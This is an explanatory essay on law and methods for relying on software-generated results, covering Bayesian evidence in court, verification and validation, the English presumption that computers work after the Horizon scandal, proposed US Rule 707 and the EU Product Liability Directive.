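# Relying on automated results without checking them: law, methods of verification and oversight

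## What it means to rely on a result that nobody has checked

Courts, government agencies, companies and professionals act every day on figures that software produced and nobody has worked out independently. For example, a laboratory reports the strength of a DNA match, or a tax office sends out a demand. The software is usually right, but its errors can do serious harm, as they did when the Post Office prosecuted British branch managers over shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting system. People who act on such figures assume, usually without saying so, that somebody implemented the algorithm (the step-by-step method of calculation) correctly.

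*The "Jury Observation Fallacy" and the use of Bayesian Networks* (Fenton and Neil, 2000) argues that, on reasonable assumptions, people should become more confident in a jury's acquittal in a serious case when they learn that the defendant had an earlier conviction for a similar crime. Most people become less confident. But police often pick suspects by their records, so the old conviction helps to explain why an innocent person stood trial.

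To show this, the paper uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables with probability tables, from which software computes updated probabilities. Readers are asked to accept Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and the accuracy of the software that applies it. Those who accept both see the results but not the calculations. The probability of guilt is about 7% after the acquittal and drops to 5% when the old conviction comes to light. According to the paper, the calculations would be difficult to do by hand even though the network has only five variables.

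Fenton and Neil had a practical reason for leaving the calculation out. In a criminal case that turned on DNA, a defence expert had explained Bayes' theorem to jurors from first principles, and the Court of Appeal objected that this took the jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". Fenton and Neil reply that nobody explains the chemistry of DNA to jurors that way. They want courts to hear the result of a Bayesian argument and "rely only on the word of experts that the tool has been used correctly".

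The two premises differ in kind. Bayes' theorem has a proof that anyone can look up. The accuracy of a software tool, such as the Hugin program that Fenton and Neil used, is a factual claim about a product, and it could be true of one release and false of the next. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because, as Fenton and Neil acknowledge, the results are only as good as the model. They assumed that a guilty person is 1,000 times more likely than an innocent one to have a similar conviction. When they raised that figure to 2,000, the effect reversed, although the software was just as accurate as before.

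### The six links

Anyone who relies on an automated result needs six things to hold: a suitable method, correct code, the right version and settings, correct input data, proper operation, and a correct reading of the output. In *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, Müller and Joosten (2023) list three requirements for programs that decide whether conduct was legal: someone has to turn the written rule into a formal one, someone has to implement it, and the data have to be correct and in the right format. The list of six divides the implementation step further and adds the reading of the output.

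In an invented case, police find a bloodstain at a burglary, and a laboratory reports that the stain and the suspect share a blood type that occurs in 1 person in 10. A program looks up that frequency, divides 1 by it and prints 10. This number is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis (the suspect left the stain) than under another (an unrelated stranger did). Any one of the six links in this case can fail while the other five hold.

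Suppose the defence is that the suspect's brother broke in. Brothers share blood types more often than strangers do. If this brother had an even chance of having the type, the match is only twice as probable if the suspect left the stain as if the brother did, so the relevant ratio is 2. The program divided correctly, but it compared the suspect with a stranger instead of the brother, which is a failure of method.

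The method may suit the case but the code may be wrong. Suppose the true frequency is 14%, but the programmer dropped everything after the first decimal place before the division. The program then uses 0.1 and prints 10 instead of about 7. Or the code may be correct, but the laboratory may have left the program set to another region's frequency table. If 1 person in 4 has the type locally, the right answer is 4.

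Input data can be wrong because a technician swapped two tubes. The real stain may be of a type that rules the suspect out, in which case the ratio is 0. A swap like this is an isolated error, but an input error can also affect every case. Regulation 561, the European rule on truck drivers' hours, prescribes universal time (UTC), but Müller and Joosten report that no tachograph, the device that logs a driver's activity, records in it. In theory, the difference can drastically affect the outcome.

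Operation fails if a full disk stops the run halfway and the screen still shows the 10 from the previous case. Some malfunctions do no harm. Hoey's *Analysis of The Police and Criminal Evidence Act, s.69* (1996) describes a drink-driving case, *McKeown v DPP*, in which a breath-testing machine's clock ran thirteen minutes slow. The court accepted expert evidence that the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

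A correct output can still be misread. If a program correctly reports a likelihood ratio of 10, an analyst would be wrong to tell the court that the odds are ten to one that the suspect left the stain. If 1,000 other people could equally well have left it and there is no other evidence, the odds after the match are 10 to 1,000, a probability of about 1%. Forensic scientists have made this mistake in real trials. Fenton and Neil cite one in which the chance of a DNA match, if the defendant was not the source, was 1 in 3 million. The scientist told the court that 1 in 3 million was the likelihood of the source being any other man.

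An audit of the source code would have caught the shortened frequency but none of the other five errors. The answer "We had the software checked" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker also says which link the check covered.

### Verification, validation and some other terms

Engineers distinguish two kinds of check, verification and validation. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. SEBoK, a reference wiki for systems engineers, has the shorter versions "The system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and "The right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*). The bloodstain program in the case of the brother passes verification but fails validation.

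| Term | Meaning | In the bloodstain case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement of what a program should compute | "Divide 1 by the local frequency of the matching blood type" |
| Implementation | The program as somebody wrote, built, configured and ran it; it is correct if it computes what the specification says | The laboratory's own copy, with its frequency table and settings |
| Verification | Checking that the implementation meets its specification, or that one result does | Dividing 1 by 0.1 on paper and getting 10 |
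| Validation | Checking by test that a system gives good enough answers for its intended use | Running the program on stains whose source the laboratory already knows |
| Opaque system | A system whose users cannot see how it reached its result, because of secrecy, complexity or both | The vendor keeps the code and the table secret, and the analyst sees only the 10 |
| Corrected result | A result that comes out after the system or its operator has adjusted, filtered or filled in the original data | The blood test gave no clear reading, and the program filled in the likeliest type |

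### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude toward a tool, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on artificial intelligence in legal work, takes this distinction from research on how people use automation. A lawyer can distrust a drafting program and still file what it wrote because the deadline is in an hour, or think highly of the program and never use it. The documents that impose duties on lawyers concern reliance and hardly mention trust, which Williams finds understandable because law regulates conduct.

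The basis for a person's confidence matters more than whether they felt confident. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, which Williams analyses, lets a lawyer verify less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Reliance is blind when a person acts on a result without evidence that the system works, either their own or from an independent source, which excludes the vendor.

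In *R v Wood* (1982), by contrast, the Court of Appeal considered a computer result that had witnesses for almost every step. A metal merchant was accused of handling stolen metal, and the prosecution had to show that metal from one of his companies matched the chemical composition of a stolen consignment. The laboratory's X-ray instrument produced only ratios. The laboratory's computer converted these into percentages, a laborious calculation that a chemist could do by hand with curves and graphs. The programmer gave evidence at the trial, as did all the chemists whom the defence wanted to question. Defence counsel eventually conceded that the program used the right formulae and constants, that the operators had used it correctly and that its answers were right. He argued only that they were inadmissible. Hoey explains that the court regarded the computer as a tool and its printout as real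 evidence, meaning an object from which a court can draw its own conclusions.

The evidence in *Wood* was strong because it concerned the very calculation at issue. Evidence about a similar task is worth much less. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a program to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. Her good experience with the summaries may be weak evidence about the drafting, and the model may have changed in the meantime under the same name. Having a procedure is not evidence either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy that lawyers must independently verify the output of its AI tool, and one of them filed invented material anyway. Williams notes that the policy did not specify how much verification that tool and that task required.

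### The calculator argument

One objection to checking software is that nobody checks a calculator's long division. Fenton makes this comparison in *The fallacy of reasoning about evidence in Court*, an undated Queen Mary University of London web page. An expert tells a court that 38,659 divided by 27,104 is 1.42632. Asked how he got the figure, he should say that he used a calculator and perhaps show that he keyed in the numbers correctly. If he described the binary arithmetic in the calculator's circuits instead, he would confuse everybody, but no one would conclude that courts should ban calculators. Fenton thinks that courts have made this mistake with Bayes' theorem. In his view, jurors should settle their assumptions and "trust a Bayesian tool to do the calculations".

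This is a sensible approach because it separates the arithmetic, which competent people cannot reasonably dispute, from the assumptions, which they can, and leaves the court's time for the assumptions. British law groups evidence in a similar way. HSE's *Computer evidence*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator, puts the output of a computer "simply used as a calculator" in the same category of real evidence as automatic telephone logs and breath-test results. But that category mainly settles whether a court may look at a printout, not whether the printout is right.

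Even for calculators, the argument covers only some of the steps. Fenton's expert can vouch for the code, the operation and, by his demonstration, the input. That leaves open whether division was the right thing to do and what 1.42632 means for the case. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) asked 120 students to simplify −5.25² with an on-screen calculator that worked properly on that question. Seven got it right. Most of the others squared the number and reported a positive answer, although the minus sign applies after the squaring.

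Four conditions seem to make the calculator a good case for relying on unchecked arithmetic. Division has a public specification, so everyone agrees what the answer should be. Spot checks are quick, since multiplication can confirm a quotient (27,104 × 1.42632 is 38,659 to the nearest whole number). Millions of people use calculators independently of one another. Errors are also supposed to be visible.

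The last of these is weaker than it looks. In their first experiment, LaCour and colleagues gave 120 students a calculator that secretly added 15% to two answers. It showed 60 for 1994 minus 1942, instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it on that problem, 20 repeated the calculation or overrode the answer. Only 8 of 109 did so when dividing 6,766 by 12. At the end, only 4 of the 120 mentioned any suspicion. A second experiment raised the error to 120%, so that in one version of the subtraction problem a grandmother's age came out as 114. This time 53 of 87 users reacted to the subtraction error, but only 16 of 110 reacted to the division error. In a third experiment, participants offered the chance of a gift card scored better on the mathematics but were not significantly more suspicious.

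These were students with little at stake, and an accountant might well do better. Still, this result makes it hard to believe that calculators are safe because users would notice errors. Their safety probably comes from the other three conditions together. If 8 users in 109 react to a wrong division, a company that sold a million faulty calculators would soon hear about it, and any of those users could prove the fault by doing the division on paper.

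Bayesian network software does fairly well in this comparison. Once the tables are fixed, Bayes' theorem gives only one answer, and Fenton and Neil printed all five of their tables, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation with a different program. Even readers who could never do the calculation can check their second premise.

Many opaque systems meet none of the four conditions, and secrecy is only one reason. The text of Regulation 561 is public, but it is in ordinary language, and Müller and Joosten point out that whoever formalises such a text has to resolve its ambiguities and sometimes even repair it. Two careful programmers could produce programs that disagree, with no agreed answer to decide between them. Spot checks are expensive too. Two months of one driver's activity come to 87,840 one-minute entries, which in the authors' view only an algorithm can judge. (Parts of the rule are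 easier. One article caps driving at 56 hours a week, and anybody can add up a week's driving.)

Having many users does not help much if their experience never accumulates. Williams finds that law firms try out AI tools in private pilots that they neither record nor share, and that published studies use methods too different for anyone to compare the results. Some of the errors are also invisible, unlike a wrong quotient. A database search exposes a fabricated citation, but a controlling precedent that the program missed leaves no trace in the draft, and to find it the lawyer has to redo the research that she used the program to avoid.

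## Who has to prove that a computer was working

When two sides in court disagree about a computer's output, one of them must first produce evidence about the computer. Usually one side owns the system, or has a contract with the company that runs it, and the other has only a printout. The rule on who must produce evidence first therefore often determines whether anyone examines the system.

"Burden of proof" can mean either of two duties. A party with the legal burden on a point must persuade the court or lose on that point. A party with only an evidential burden must point to enough evidence to make the matter a real issue, which the other side must then deal with. A presumption relieves one party of having to prove something until the opponent has met one of these burdens.

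In an invented case, a warehouse's stock program shows 40 phones missing from a locked cage, and only one clerk had the key that week. Nobody counted the phones by hand before the next delivery went into the cage. The clerk, on trial for theft, says that no phones were missing. Nobody saw him take any, so the program's figure is the only evidence that a theft took place.

### Section 69 and the reasons for repealing it

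Until 2000, an English prosecutor would have had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 before the court could consider the figure. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the relevant part. Anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. That exception for harmless faults covered the breath-testing machine with the slow clock.

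The courts made this requirement easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on till rolls that showed no sale of the goods. A store detective with no technical knowledge told the court that the tills had been running without trouble. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was enough. A witness needed to know what the computer was supposed to do and be able to say that it was doing it. The clerk's supervisor could probably have satisfied section 69 in the same way.

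In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. In its report, *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings: Hearsay and Related Topics*, the Commission argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data that somebody entered, and that section 69 did not address these. It also argued that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify, and that a party who had received a document from someone else's computer might be unable to say anything about how that computer worked. Finally, it considered the law inconsistent, because an expert could base an opinion on a printout that nobody had proved under section 69, while a party who put the same printout in evidence had to prove it.

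The argument about obvious errors now looks weakest. In the study by LaCour and colleagues, most students given a rigged calculator did not react to a wrong division, and the errors in Horizon were not obvious to the courts that relied on them to convict people. The argument about intricacy can support either side, because if a system is too complicated for its owner to certify, it is hard to see why a court should assume that it works. But the point about other people's computers is still a good one. In a fraud trial the prosecution may need records from a dozen banks, none of which is a party to the case, and section 69 required evidence about each bank's system even if nobody doubted the records.

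The Commission replaced section 69 with reliance on an older rule of common law (law that judges make), under which courts presume that mechanical instruments such as speedometers were working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Parliament repealed the section through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the presumption has covered computers since 2000. The analogy with instruments is imperfect. A speedometer that reads 10% high today will probably read 10% high tomorrow, so a test after the event is good evidence of its state at the time. But a stock program can record ten thousand deliveries correctly and fail only when two people book in the same pallet at once, and a test the next morning would probably miss that fault.

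### How a defendant rebuts the presumption

On paper, the defendant has little to prove. According to the UK government, once someone shows that the software *may* not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it was. The Law Commission expected the prosecution to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant who relied on a computer to prove it on the balance of probabilities. So the clerk only has to raise a real possibility that the stock program failed.

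His difficulty is finding evidence to raise it with. A bare denial that phones were missing would probably not be enough, because it is not evidence about the program. An error report from that week might be enough, or a similar unexplained shortage at another warehouse, or a record that the vendor corrected the stock module a month later. The owner or the vendor holds all of this evidence. About the only check he can make alone is whether the opening stock on the printout plus deliveries minus dispatches equals the closing stock, and the printout would pass that check even if the program had recorded a delivery twice.

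Peers who have campaigned on this argue in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that a party can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. When a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Justice in 2022 whether it would assess the presumption, a minister replied that there were no plans to review it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022), his reasons were that the presumption has "wide application" and can be rebutted if there is evidence to the contrary. The second reason helps someone in the clerk's position only if they can get that evidence, which is the point in dispute.

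The defendant can try to get evidence of a computer fault through disclosure. The prosecution has to hand over unused material that might reasonably undermine its case or assist the defence, and an error log could well qualify. But the prosecutor has to know that the log exists, recognise why it matters and get it from a vendor who may not want to hand it over. The volume of material makes this harder. *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a Home Office announcement from July 2026, puts the average fraud case at over 4 million documents. The Home Office plans to let police use software to identify, sort and summarise files that officers now go through by hand. The software may well find more than tired officers do, but a defendant's chance of getting evidence against one program could then depend on another program.

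### The call for evidence and what came of it

The ministry reconsidered the presumption after the Horizon scandal. On 21 January 2025 it published a call for evidence, open until 15 April, on whether the presumption was fit for purpose in criminal cases, how hard it was to rebut and what might replace it. The UK government's press release for the call, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, stated that the presumption had "proved flawed" in the scandal.

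Much of the call concerned scope. The ministry pointed out that section 69, if Parliament simply brought it back, could now cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. The ministry therefore proposed to confine reform to evidence that software generates, and gave as examples accounting programs like Horizon, automated fraud or plagiarism detection, and automated reports built from records that people enter into devices. It would leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records, and its examples of this were messages, photographs, video, breathalyser readouts and reports of what police extracted from a mobile phone.

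The last two items don't fit well on that list. A breath-testing machine calculates an alcohol level from a measurement rather than capturing a number that already exists. It may still be reasonable to leave the machine out, but the reason would be that it does one narrow thing that a laboratory can test against samples of known strength. Phone extraction raises a different problem because the same product can both copy a phone's contents, which is recording, and pick out the owner's key contacts from that copy, which generates something new.

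PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, also wanted a narrower term than "computer evidence" in its response to the call. It proposed "software-generated digital evidence" for the direct output of a computer process, and set out a hierarchy that separates rule-based systems, semi-automated technologies and complex probabilistic ones. It considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated because neither suits software whose outputs are uncertain. The clerk's program has a right answer, the number of phones in the cage. But when a program estimates how likely it is that two faces match, a court that knows it was "operating properly" still knows little about how often the estimate is wrong.

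As of September 2026 the call's web page still said that a summary of the responses would follow "in due course". Meanwhile several members of the House of Lords tried to change the law themselves. They had already proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Speaking on those amendments, Lord Clement-Jones argued that the law "assumes an untruth about computer reliability", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer, moved an addition to the Victims and Courts Bill, Amendment 61, which would have reinstated section 69 as it stood. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, supported it. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the debate and asked the government to return with a proposal before the bill's next stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims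 and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The next day Baroness Brinton told the House that everyone in that debate, including the minister, had agreed that the presumption must change, as Parallel Parliament records.

Chakrabarti's second attempt, Amendment 21, was more careful. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence on any of three grounds: nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to challenge it. This would have met much of the Law Commission's complaint, because the dozen banks would have had nothing to prove unless somebody had a reason to question their records. It would also have helped the clerk, who would have needed a reasonable challenge instead of evidence of a fault. But the amendment didn't define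 a reasonable challenge, so a strict judge could have asked for much the same evidence as before.

On 10 March 2026 she withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, had understood from a meeting with the minister, Baroness Levitt, that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. "Maybe that is right," he said in the debate, as Parallel Parliament reports, but he noted that this left the presumption in place. He also asked for matching changes to the rules for civil cases. The bill became the UK Parliament's Victims and Courts Act 2026 on 8 May without the amendment. Lord Stockwood, another minister, had spoken of work under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on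 computer evidence*. So far the government has raised the prospect of procedural rules and guidance, but not of a bill to abolish the presumption.

### Routine evidence against hidden faults

The main argument for keeping some form of presumption is the number of cases that rely on computer evidence. Such evidence is used in cases of fraud, rape and serious sexual offences, and in large numbers of prosecutions for driving offences. If every defendant could demand proof that a camera or database had worked, courts that already have long backlogs would spend days on systems that nobody seriously doubts. Some defendants would demand proof only to cause delay. Baroness Kidron, who supports reform, accepted in the March debate that the widespread use of computers was a real problem.

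Arbuthnot replied with examples from other countries, taken from a letter the minister had sent him. He reported that French courts require digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Their criminal courts, he observed, "have not ground to a halt". This is suggestive, but it is one peer's summary of a letter, and it gives no figures for what the extra proof costs or how often courts there insist on it. It does show that a modern court system can run without the presumption.

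Critics also argue that the rule puts the work of finding a fault on the person for whom it is hardest and most expensive. Kidron asked how a person caught out by a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system". The owner of the stock program can search its own error log in an afternoon, while the clerk would need a lawyer, an expert and probably a court order to do the same. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes an example from the justice system itself, where it emerged in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

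The volume argument is strongest when nobody disputes the computer's output or an ordinary witness could confirm it, while the access argument is strongest when the output is disputed and no other evidence proves the point. A rule could treat these cases differently, as Amendment 21 tried to do.

### Whether the presumption convicted the sub-postmasters

Supporters of reform often treat the Horizon convictions as proof of their case. Chakrabarti told the Lords that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases and led to serious harm. A rival explanation is that the convictions happened because the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, failed to disclose what it knew about the system's faults.

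The Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) supports the second account. The court quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose material about Horizon's reliability, although it knew of serious problems. With that material, the defendants would have had their evidence to the contrary, and the burden would have moved to the prosecution under the existing law. On this view, the presumption would have worked as designed if the prosecutor had been honest.

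Some of the disputed Post Office prosecutions took place before the presumption existed. Lord Beamish, another long-standing campaigner, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whose conviction had just been overturned under the Horizon legislation. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts*). Many prosecutions based on Capture, a Post Office accounting program that preceded Horizon and that Beamish says was also faulty, probably went through the courts under section 69 as well. Beamish puts the Capture cases at fewer than 30. According to the same source, the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

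It is therefore hard to argue that section 69 would have prevented the scandal. After *Shephard*, the Post Office would have needed only a witness who could say that Horizon was running normally, and it had many people who believed that. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so nobody had to prove anything about the computer in their cases.

But the presumption was also partly to blame. Failing to disclose is easier when the law does not require anyone to ask whether the system worked. A prosecutor who has to prove reliability must at least find a witness and prepare them for questions about known faults, and someone may open the error log in the process. Under the presumption, the Post Office could present a shortfall as a fact and leave the defendant to explain it. In *Hamilton*, the Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office for proceeding as if the accused had to prove that no loss had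 occurred. It seems most plausible that failed disclosure was the direct cause, and that the presumption made this failure easy to commit and hard to notice. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition in the March debate, went further and called the need to remove the presumption "now clear".

If that reading is right, moving the burden of proof without improving disclosure would mainly produce more witnesses like the store detective. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, and several computer scientists and lawyers had proposed a two-stage remedy that deals with both in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer first discloses documents that any professionally run system should already have, including the log of known errors, security and audit reports, and records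 of how the operator handled error reports and changes to the system. If these are in order, the case can go on without a technical dispute. If they show a fault that might matter, or if the party cannot produce them, that party must then prove that the problem did not affect the evidence.

This would change a great deal for the clerk, who would not have to guess which record to ask for. A missing error log would count against the warehouse instead of him. The burden on an honest owner should be modest, since the first stage involves copying documents, not examining code. The approach works less well for the many systems that nobody runs professionally, such as a small shop's spreadsheet, which have no log to disclose. A strict rule would exclude evidence from such systems or require an expert for it, while a lenient one would admit evidence from the systems most likely to be wrong. Even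 where a log exists, it will not show faults that the operator never noticed or chose not to record.

### United States: the party who offers the output goes first

In US federal courts, the party offering a computer's output has to show something about the system from the start, though usually not much. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party to authenticate the output, which means showing that it is what the party claims. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find this, and Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify it in writing instead of testifying. The warehouse's IT manager could sign such a certificate for the stock program.

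Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. When an expert uses software to reach an opinion, these requirements also apply to the software.

Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, describes the gap between the two rules in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury that it picked out the defendant. The officer "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the program works. If a human examiner had compared the faces, Rule 702 would apply to the examiner. Because a program compared them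 and the officer offers no opinion, the rule does not clearly apply to anyone.

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have come under Rule 702 when given by a witness. It made an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline and held two hearings. Three comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

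Opponents objected to the rule for different reasons. Some thought it went too far, since "machine-generated" could cover a fax or an email, and nobody could say exactly what a simple scientific instrument was. Others feared that it would do too little, or even do harm by giving parties an official way to offer a program's conclusions without an expert whom the other side could cross-examine. Still others called it premature, including the Department of Justice, whose representative said at the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026 that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already require an expert where they thought one necessary.

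The public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, disputed this. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to get data off phones. A plain copy of a phone might need no expert, she said, but the output of an AI tool that searched the copy for patterns and relationships should have to meet the Rule 702 standards. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the present rules a judge could admit that kind of analysis through an ordinary witness with no reliability test. The department may be right that the cases are still few, but defendants have no easy way to show that such evidence is unreliable, so the lack of successful challenges does not show that it is reliable.

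The revised draft that most members preferred replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exception for instruments. It writes the four requirements of Rule 702 into Rule 707: the evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods. The proponent would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to get reasonable notice. The rule would not cover matters that a court can take as known. The committee's reporter gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

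The explanatory note to the draft is more detailed than the English proposals. Under it, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case at hand, and whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should also ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, for example through research licences. A vendor's refusal to give access would therefore count against the party offering the evidence, which reverses the English position. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but could still admit it if an expert explains how developers trained the system and cites studies showing a low error rate.

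This draft would help the clerk little, because its definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that adds deliveries and subtracts dispatches arguably does none of these. A prosecutor would probably still need to satisfy only Rule 901(b)(9). Yet a program can be badly wrong without predicting anything, as Horizon was. The English ministry's proposed scope is wider than the draft's, and accounting software is first on its list.

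The Advisory Committee decided on 7 May not to publish the revised draft yet. It sent its report to the Standing Committee, the body above it, for the meeting of 3 and 4 June 2026, and included Rule 707 for information, without asking for a vote. It plans to ask technologists and trial lawyers about the draft at a mini-conference during its autumn 2026 meeting. Furman told members that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and he accepted that the conference would add another year.

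The same conference is due to discuss a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Its structure is close to that of the English presumption, though it concerns forgery rather than malfunction. Someone who claims that a video is fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and then the party offering the video must prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The Department of Justice's representative asked how anyone could produce that initial evidence if good deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter suggested that there would be other signs, such as which device the file came from. Furman thought that a defendant's sworn statement that he was not the person in the video might be enough, while the reporter insisted that a simple claim would not. What a defendant like the clerk must produce is also unsettled in English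 law.

### European Union: presuming a defect because proof is too hard

The European Union has gone furthest in favouring the person without access when proof is difficult, but only in civil claims for compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover someone whose only harm from a false figure is the loss of a job.

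Suppose instead that the software in an insulin pump calculates a patient's doses, and the patient collapses after a large one. As usual, she has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the pump breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused her harm.

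Article 10(4) covers the case in which the manufacturer discloses everything but the patient cannot make sense of thousands of pages about a dosing algorithm. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is at least likely. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), she should give arguments for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

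The word "likely" will probably cause the most argument. It has to mean something less than ordinary proof, because otherwise Article 10(4) would add nothing, but the directive sets no numerical threshold and national courts have different standards of proof. A blood test consistent with an overdose, a pump log showing a dose far above her usual range, and reports of similar events from other patients would seem a good start. A collapse with no log and several other possible causes would not be enough, however complicated the software.

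Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules apply to products that come onto the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, and under it the injured person has to prove the defect without these presumptions.

### Who must show what

| Rule | Who goes first, and what they must show | When the burden moves |
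|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 69 (until 2000) | The party relying on the computer shows that it was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the document | It stayed with that party, although a non-expert witness could be enough |
| England and Wales, presumption (since 2000) | The opponent points to evidence that the computer may not have been working | The party relying on it must then prove that it was, and the prosecution must do so beyond reasonable doubt |
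| Amendment 21 (withdrawn March 2026) | The opponent makes a reasonable challenge | The party relying on the evidence must then satisfy the court that it is reliable |
| Marshall and colleagues' proposal | The party relying on the computer discloses error logs, audits and change records | If the records are missing or show a relevant fault, that party must prove that it did not affect the evidence |
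| US Rule 901(b)(9) | The party offering the output gives enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the system is accurate | The opponent can then attack the output before the jury |
| US Rule 702 | The party offering an expert shows that the expert's data, methods and application are more likely than not reliable | It stays with that party until the judge admits the evidence; the opponent can then attack it before the jury |
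| US draft Rule 707 (not in force) | The party offering AI output without an expert witness at trial meets the same standard, ordinarily with an expert's explanation to the judge | As under Rule 702 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products from after 9 December 2026) | The injured person proves defect, harm and causal link | If proof is excessively difficult and a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it and the manufacturer must rebut it; failure to disclose also triggers a presumption of defect |

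## When a system corrects the data before reporting a result

A rule about who must prove that a computer was working is useful only if someone kept the records needed to prove it. Those records matter most when a system corrects its data before reporting a result, because the person who receives the result may not know that the data changed.

Correcting data often makes a system's results more accurate. Measurements contain noise, so a shop's scale may average several readings before it shows a weight. A program may fill in a missing value with the most likely one, as the laboratory's program did with the unclear blood test. A system may also correct for a known fault in its equipment, for example by adding thirteen minutes to the time from a clock that runs thirteen minutes slow.

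A correction can contain a guess that isn't visible in the final figure. Suppose an electricity meter shows 100 units on Monday night and 130 on Wednesday night, and Tuesday's reading never reaches the supplier. The supplier's program fills in 115, halfway between the two. The total of 30 units is right. But if electricity costs 20p a unit on Tuesday and 40p on Wednesday, the program charges £9, although the correct bill could be anything from £6 (if the household used all 30 units on Tuesday) to £12 (if it used them all on Wednesday).

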